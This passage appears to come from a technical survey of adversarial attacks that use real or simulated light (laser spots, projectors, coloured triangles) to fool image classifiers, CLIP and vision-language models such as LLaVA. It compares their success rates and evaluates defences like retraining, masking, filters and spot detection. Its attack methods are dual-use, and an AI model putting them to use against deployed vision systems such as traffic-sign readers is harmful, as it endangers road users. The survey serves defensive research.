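$$B_i = \int_{t_i}^{t_i+e} L(t)\,dt$$

where $L(t)$ is the strength of the light. A lamp that flickers thousands of times a second looks steady to a person, but different rows catch different parts of the cycle, so the picture has stripes. If each row starts 15 microseconds after the last and the light flickers 1,000 times a second, the stripes repeat about every 67 rows. They disappear if the exposure lasts exactly one millisecond, because every row then collects light from one complete cycle.

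Sayles and colleagues, whom Hu and Shi cite, used this effect in 2021 to create adversarial examples that people can't see. Stripes are less flexible than spots in one respect, because the attacker can control rows but not separate points within a row. They are much harder for a bystander to notice, but the attacker has to know or measure the camera's timing.

A pulsed light might also exploit high dynamic range (HDR) imaging. Many HDR cameras merge a long and a short exposure, which helps against steady glare because the short exposure still shows detail in bright areas. A pulse that falls within only one exposure could leave the camera with two conflicting pictures to merge. Laser spots don't need this timing, since a steady spot appears in every exposure.

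### Light against newer models

The evidence for newer models comes mostly from CLIP, which matches pictures with text. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, changed the lighting of whole photographs with a simulated attack called ITA. It describes three light sources with 12 numbers: a position, intensity and radius for each. The brightness that source $i$ adds at a point $z$ is

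$$F_i(z) = I_i \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z - (x_i, y_i)\rVert^2}{2r_i^2}\right)$$

so each light is strongest at its centre and fades smoothly. An image generator called IC-Light then redraws the photograph with this lighting. An evolutionary search adjusts the lights, with a penalty for making the picture look too different from the original.

On 300 photographs from the COCO collection, the attack lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP from 93% to 51%. Random lighting alone lowered it to 67%, so the search accounted for 16 points of the 42-point drop. Part of the drop may come from IC-Light changing other details when it redraws a picture. Redrawing each photograph with its original lighting would show how much these changes lower accuracy.

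MSLA, an attack by Zhao and colleagues, adds one simulated triangle of light to a photograph. It lowered the same model's accuracy on the same photographs from 93% to 11%. The triangle covers much less of the picture than ITA's lighting, but Zhao and colleagues didn't penalise changes in appearance or test random triangles. If their program blends the triangle with the photograph, the fixed opacity of 0.5 halves the contrast underneath, which real light wouldn't do.

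One of their tests suggests a simple improvement to AdvLS. When the search only minimised the correct label's score, as AdvLS does, the four CLIP models' accuracies were 16% to 53%. Zhao and colleagues then minimised the logarithm of the score and also rewarded the search for spreading the remaining probability over many labels, which lowered the range to 11% to 36%. The logarithm helps because a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 then counts as much as one from 0.8 to 0.4.

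The triangles also disrupted models that answer questions about pictures. Accuracy fell from 64% to 26% for LLaVA-1.6 and from 63% to 6% for one version of BLIP-2. But Zhao and colleagues made these pictures by attacking the same kind of image encoder that the models use. An attacker who doesn't know which encoder a commercial model contains would probably do worse.

In the physical test, a torch shone through a coloured plastic sheet and a paper cut-out onto objects, which were filmed for five to seven seconds. The light fooled the models in some frames. OpenAI's CLIP had done worst in simulation but was among the less vulnerable models in this test. Simulated laser spots also did not reliably predict which networks real lasers would fool.

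These results make it plausible that laser spots would fool some vision transformers, since a small patch of simulated light was enough. We can't infer from them how often this would happen, because a triangle has straight edges and sharp corners that a disc lacks, and Zhao and colleagues allowed a long search. Running AdvLS on the same 300 photographs, with random spots as a control, would give a much better estimate.

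### The main attacks side by side

The success rates below come from different photographs, models, budgets and definitions of success, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. "Scores" means the attacker uses only the model's outputs, and "weights" means the attacker needs access to the model itself. For ITA and MSLA, the success rate is the fall in accuracy divided by the clean accuracy.

| Attack | Light source | Free numbers | Knowledge | Model | Simulated success | Physical success |
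|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nichols and Jasper | Projector, one square | 5 | Scores | ResNet38, ten labels | – | Lower scores for 6 of 10 toys |
| AdvLB | One laser beam | 5 | Scores | ResNet50 | 95.1% | 100% indoors, 77.43% outdoors |
| AdvLS | Laser spots | 50–250 simulated, 20 physical | Scores | ResNet50 | 75.8–87.7% | 100% indoors, 66.7% outdoors |
| AdvNB | Neon discs | Up to 7 per disc | Scores | ResNet50 | 84.4% | 81.82% |
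| AdvCL | Coloured triangle | 10 | Scores | ResNet50 | 87.9% | 100% indoors, 83.5% outdoors |
| AdvCP | Projector, one colour | 12 simulated, 4 physical | Scores | ImageNet classifier | 97.60% | 100% indoors, 82.14% outdoors |
| CAPAA | Projector, whole pattern | Every projector pixel | Weights | Three convolutional networks | – | 82.02% indoors |
| VIPA | Projector, whole pattern | 1.92 million | Weights | Inception v3, ViT, ConvNeXt v2 | – | 74.89% indoors |
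| ITA | Simulated lamps | 12 | Scores | OpenAI CLIP | 45% | – |
| MSLA | Coloured triangle | 9 | Scores | OpenAI CLIP | 88% | Some video frames |

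## What protects a classifier against laser spots?

Hu and colleagues did not test any defence against AdvLS, and no later work appears to have tested one against laser spots. The closest evidence comes from researchers who retrained networks on pictures with other kinds of light drawn into them. Retraining made the attacks fail more often, but they still succeeded on at least 70% of the ImageNet photographs.

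### Training on random beams

Duan and colleagues, who introduced the single-beam attack AdvLB, retrained ResNet50 after adding a random laser beam to about half of the training pictures. They then ran AdvLB against the new network:

| | Ordinary ResNet50 | Retrained ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean photographs | 78.19% | 78.40% |
| AdvLB success rate | 95.1% | 77.2% |
| Average queries | 834 | 2,576 |

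The retraining does not seem to reduce clean accuracy, which rose by 0.21 points, or about 105 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. Duan and colleagues suggest that the beams help the network generalise, but two training runs of the same network could easily differ by that much.

The rise in queries may only reflect the lower success rate. Suppose that the averages include failures, that each failure uses the full budget of $B$ queries, and that a success takes $s$ queries on average. Then

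$$0.049B + 0.951s = 834, \qquad 0.228B + 0.772s = 2576$$

Both equations hold if $B \approx 10{,}100$ and $s \approx 357$. In that case, the photographs that AdvLB still spoils are no harder to spoil than before, and the additional failures account for all the extra queries.

Training on random beams minimises the average loss over beams $l_\theta$, while worst-case training minimises the loss for the most harmful beam:

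$$\text{random: } \min_w\ \mathbb{E}_\theta\, \ell\big(f_w(x + l_\theta), y\big) \qquad \text{worst case: } \min_w\ \max_\theta\, \ell\big(f_w(x + l_\theta), y\big)$$

Here $w$ stands for the network's weights and $\ell$ for the loss. Duan and colleagues chose random beams because searching for the worst ones would take too much computation. A normal training step takes about as much computation as three runs of the network. If the program also made 834 queries for each of half the pictures, training would take about 140 times as much computation. Drawing ten random beams on each picture and training on the most harmful one would take only about four times as much as normal training.

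After training on random arrangements of laser spots, a network can still be fooled by the rare arrangements that an attacker looks for. Suppose the training lowers the share of arrangements that fool the network on a given photograph from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. The network will pass almost any test that uses a single random arrangement, but an attacker who tries 1,000 of them will still succeed 63% of the time.

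It is also unclear whether training on lines would protect a network against discs. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) found that robustness carried over surprisingly well to patches of other shapes, which gives some reason for optimism. Training directly on spots of varied number, size, colour and strength would be safer.

### Neon discs and coloured projections

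*Adversarial Neon Beam* describes a defence against AdvNB, the attack that uses neon discs. The researchers took 50 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and added 20 discs to each, in 27 different colours. They retrained ResNet50 on the resulting 1.35 million pictures. Hu and colleagues did the same with the coloured projections of AdvCP.

On fixed sets of attacked pictures, the retrained networks were usually more than 90% accurate. But when the researchers ran the attacks again, this time against the retrained networks, most of them succeeded:

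| Attack | Success before | Success after | Queries before | Queries after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvNB | 84.4% | 70.7% | 189.7 | 353.8 |
| AdvCP | 97.6% | 78.2% | 107.4 | 329.6 |

The two kinds of result are compatible. A fixed picture gives the attack one chance, while a new search gives it hundreds.

The 90% figure is also suspicious because an ordinary ResNet50 classifies only 76% to 81% of clean validation photographs correctly, so a retrained one shouldn't reach 90% on attacked photographs it has never seen. The test photographs were probably also in the training set, perhaps under light of another colour. Neither paper says that the researchers kept the training and test photographs separate, and neither main text reports the retrained network's accuracy on clean photographs.

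The AdvCP query counts are doubtful too. Another table in the same paper gives 597.4 queries for the undefended ResNet50. If that number is right, the retraining reduced the number of queries the attack needed.

Better general training also helps a little. AdvNB succeeded 79.8% of the time against a ResNet50 trained with AugMix, which mixes distorted copies of each training picture. It succeeded 77.2% of the time against ResNet50-RS and 76.4% against NF-ResNet50, two updated designs. None of the three models had trained on neon light, but their improvement was between a third and three fifths of that from retraining on it.

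### A circle of light on traffic signs

Retraining worked much better on traffic signs. In the 2024 paper *Natural Light Can Also be Dangerous*, Hsiao, Huang and colleagues attacked four small sign classifiers with a single circle of simulated sunlight or torchlight. To choose the circle's two coordinates and radius, the search changes each one slightly, measures the effect on the classifier's loss, and moves in the direction that increases the loss.

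Hsiao and colleagues retrained the classifiers on attacked pictures made with this method. They also tried three defences that alter each picture before classification: JPEG compression, random resizing and padding, and a neural network that tries to remove adversarial changes (NRP). These are the attack's success rates in simulated daylight, with 120 queries per picture:

| Classifier | No defence | JPEG | Resizing and padding | NRP | Retrained |
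|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German signs, network 1 | 65% | 61% | 67% | 68% | 18% |
| German signs, network 2 | 61% | 66% | 63% | 64% | 17% |
| American signs, network 1 | 82% | 76% | 76% | 78% | 21% |
| American signs, network 2 | 73% | 68% | 77% | 77% | 12% |

JPEG compression did little, probably because it mainly discards fine detail and a circle of light is a large, smooth shape. Laser spots would likely survive compression too, unless they were only a few pixels wide.

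Retraining may have worked so much better here than on ImageNet for several reasons. The training pictures came from the attack itself instead of from random light. A single circle also has far fewer possible arrangements than a group of spots, so the training pictures could include a good sample of them. Finally, the classifiers had only 43 or 16 possible labels. The main text doesn't report the retrained classifiers' accuracy on ordinary signs, which retraining may have lowered.

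### Can masks cover scattered spots?

Some patch defences offer a guarantee, which retraining doesn't. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, describe one that works with any image classifier:

1. The program covers part of the picture with a mask and classifies the rest. It repeats this with the mask in different positions, chosen so that at least one of them hides the whole patch.
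2. If all the answers agree, it outputs that label.
3. If they disagree, it takes each minority answer, leaves that mask in place and adds a second mask in every position. If all the new answers match the minority answer, it outputs that label. Otherwise, it discards the answer.
4. If it discards every minority answer, it outputs the majority answer.

If the classifier labels the clean photograph correctly under every possible pair of masks, then any mask that hides the patch gives the correct answer, and adding a second mask doesn't change it. The defence rejects a wrong minority answer because one of the second masks will hide the patch and restore the correct label. This holds whatever the patch looks like, even if the attacker knows the classifier's weights and the defence. On ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues report 83.9% clean accuracy and a guarantee for 62.1% of photographs against one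 square patch covering 2% of the picture.

Ten discs with a radius of 5 pixels cover even less, about 1.6%, but they are scattered. A single mask would have to cover the smallest rectangle that contains them all. If $n$ spots have random centres, that rectangle covers on average about

$$\left(\frac{n-1}{n+1}\right)^2$$

of the picture, which is 67% for ten spots and 92% for fifty. If the attacker keeps the spots on a road sign, the rectangle is smaller, but it hides most of the sign.

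Using a separate mask for each spot is no better. With 36 possible positions on a 224 by 224 image, each mask has to be 46 pixels wide to guarantee that one of the positions covers a disc 11 pixels across. Ten masks could hide 42% of the image, and the second round could double that. There are about 254 million ways to choose ten of the 36 positions. With 400 positions, the masks could be 21 pixels wide and ten of them would hide only 9% of the image, but the number of combinations would rise to about $2.6 \times 10^{19}$.

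Some certified defences cannot handle even two patches. *MRCert* leaves three model variants out of its two-patch comparison because the masks would affect every region from which those models extract features. The guarantee also assumes that nothing outside the patch changes, which would be false if a real laser spot had a halo or made the camera darken the picture.

*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* also considers sparse attacks, which can change a limited number of pixels anywhere in the picture. Laser spots are more like these attacks than like a single patch, but Chiang and colleagues call their results preliminary. Xiang and colleagues add that the defence's training method requires so much computation that it suits only small networks and low-resolution images.

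In *Filtered-ViT*, Khanal, Faid and Narayan (2025) give up the guarantee and try to remove several patches at once. They add to a vision transformer a median filter that replaces suspicious pixels with a typical colour from their surroundings. On ImageNet, the model was 79.8% accurate on clean photographs and 46.3% on photographs with four adversarial patches, each covering 1% of the picture.

Whether such a filter would remove laser spots depends on their size. A simple median filter erases a disc only if the disc fills less than half of its window. A 13 by 13 pixel window is enough for a radius of 5 pixels, but a radius of 20 requires a 51 by 51 window. The larger window would also erase much of the object unless the filter changed only the spots.

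### Filters and cameras that resist glare

A filter on the camera lens could block the laser's wavelength. Green laser pointers usually emit at 532 nanometres, and a filter that blocks a narrow band around that wavelength would stop most of the laser light but little of the daylight. It would also work against brief or dim spots, because it is always in place and removes the same share of weak and strong light. But the attacker can switch to another colour. Duan and colleagues used pointers at 450, 532 and 680 nanometres, and a camera that blocked all three bands would lose more of the scene's colour.

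Other optics protect against a laser aimed into the camera. In *Learning to See Through Dazzle* (2024), Peng, Fleet and colleagues placed a transparent mask beside the lens to spread the laser's light over hundreds of pixels. This makes the brightest point on the sensor about 1,000 times weaker, but it blurs the whole picture. A neural network then removes the blur and fills in what the laser wiped out, at 25 frames per second for images of 256 by 256 pixels.

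In simulation, the system handled red lasers up to a million times as strong as the level that saturates the sensor. The laboratory test used a single scene and a laser about 10,000 times as strong as that level. The researchers measured the quality of the restored pictures with the peak signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{1}{\text{mean squared error}}$$

The best version in the laboratory reached 26.03 decibels, or a typical error of about 5% of the brightness range. The version that did best in simulation, with 27.67 decibels, reached only 22.13 in the laboratory. Peng and colleagues think the reason may be reflections inside the lens, which their simulation left out.

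Peng, Gemar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through Flare*, extended the method from one red wavelength to the whole visible spectrum. They report a 10.1% improvement in image quality over the earlier mask, but only in simulation. It is unclear how much better the new mask suppresses lasers, because the text gives a figure of 5 times on average and a figure caption gives 100 times.

Neither paper tests a classifier, and neither system is likely to help against AdvLS. A spot on a road sign may be only about as bright as the daylight around it, far dimmer than the light these systems were built to handle. The camera records the spot as part of the sign, so a perfect restoration would include it. A shorter exposure, another standard protection against glare, would darken the sign and the spot by the same factor.

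### Looking for the spots

A program could also search each picture for small round areas where the green channel is at its maximum and the red and blue are much lower. This search would catch a brief flash if it appeared in the frame being classified, but it could miss a dim spot or one on a white surface, where added green light barely shows.

Dimming the light makes the attack less effective, though. In simulation, AdvCP fooled ResNet50 on 97.5% of photographs at an intensity of 0.8, but on 61.9% at 0.3 and 24.6% at 0.1. A detector that misses faint spots could therefore still be useful if it forces the attacker to use them.

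Deciding what to do after an alarm is harder than detecting the spots. Green traffic lights and indicator lamps would cause false alarms, and if the classifier refuses to answer whenever it finds a spot, an attacker can disable it with one laser pointer. Xiang and colleagues raise the same objection to defences that only detect patches, since a driverless car may have no human to take over. Painting over the spots and classifying the repaired picture would let the classifier keep answering.

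Comparing video frames works best against brief spots. If a car combines nine frames by majority vote, a flash that appears in one of them changes only one vote. A steady spot is different. If the attack fools the classifier in each frame with probability $p$, and the frames are independent, it fools the majority with probability

$$\sum_{k=5}^{9} \binom{9}{k} p^k (1-p)^{9-k}$$

This probability is only 1% with $p = 0.17$, the highest success rate for AdvLS in the driving simulation. It is 86% with $p = 0.667$, the overall success rate in the outdoor photographs, so voting would make the attack more successful unless the wrong answers were split among several labels. A program could instead look for spots that suddenly appear, but the attacker could switch the lasers on before the car arrived.

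A second ordinary camera would record the same spots, because they are on the object, but it might still help if its angle changes their arrangement enough that they no longer fool the classifier. An infrared camera or a laser scanner that doesn't detect green light wouldn't record the spots, however bright or brief they were. These sensors could confirm that a sign is octagonal, though they may not capture its lettering.

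### Attackers who know about the defence

A defence can look strong only because the attack in the test wasn't designed to beat it. Chiang and colleagues found that simple attacks with full access to the model easily broke most existing defences that clean up a picture before classification. The attacker includes the cleaning step when calculating how to change the picture.

AdvLS would adapt to such a step automatically if the attacker could query the whole system, because the confidence scores would already reflect it. A separate spot detector would need one change to the search:

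$$\arg\min_{G_\theta}\ f_Y\big(S(X, G_\theta)\big) + \lambda D\big(S(X, G_\theta)\big)$$

Here $D$ is the detector's score and $\lambda$ is the weight the attacker gives to avoiding an alarm. If the attacker can also adjust the brightness, this search would tend to find spots just too faint to detect.

The retraining experiments pass part of this test. For AdvLB, AdvNB, AdvCP and the circle of light, the researchers ran the search again on the defended network. But they used the same kind of light as in training, and for AdvNB the same number of discs, with the same radius and intensity. An attacker who knew those settings could try others. Hsiao and colleagues also stopped at 120 queries because more had helped little against the undefended classifiers, but more might help against the retrained ones.

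*PatchCleanser* covers any attack that stays within the patch. *Filtered-ViT*'s 46.3% is its accuracy under one patch attack, LaVAN, so a better attack could lower it.
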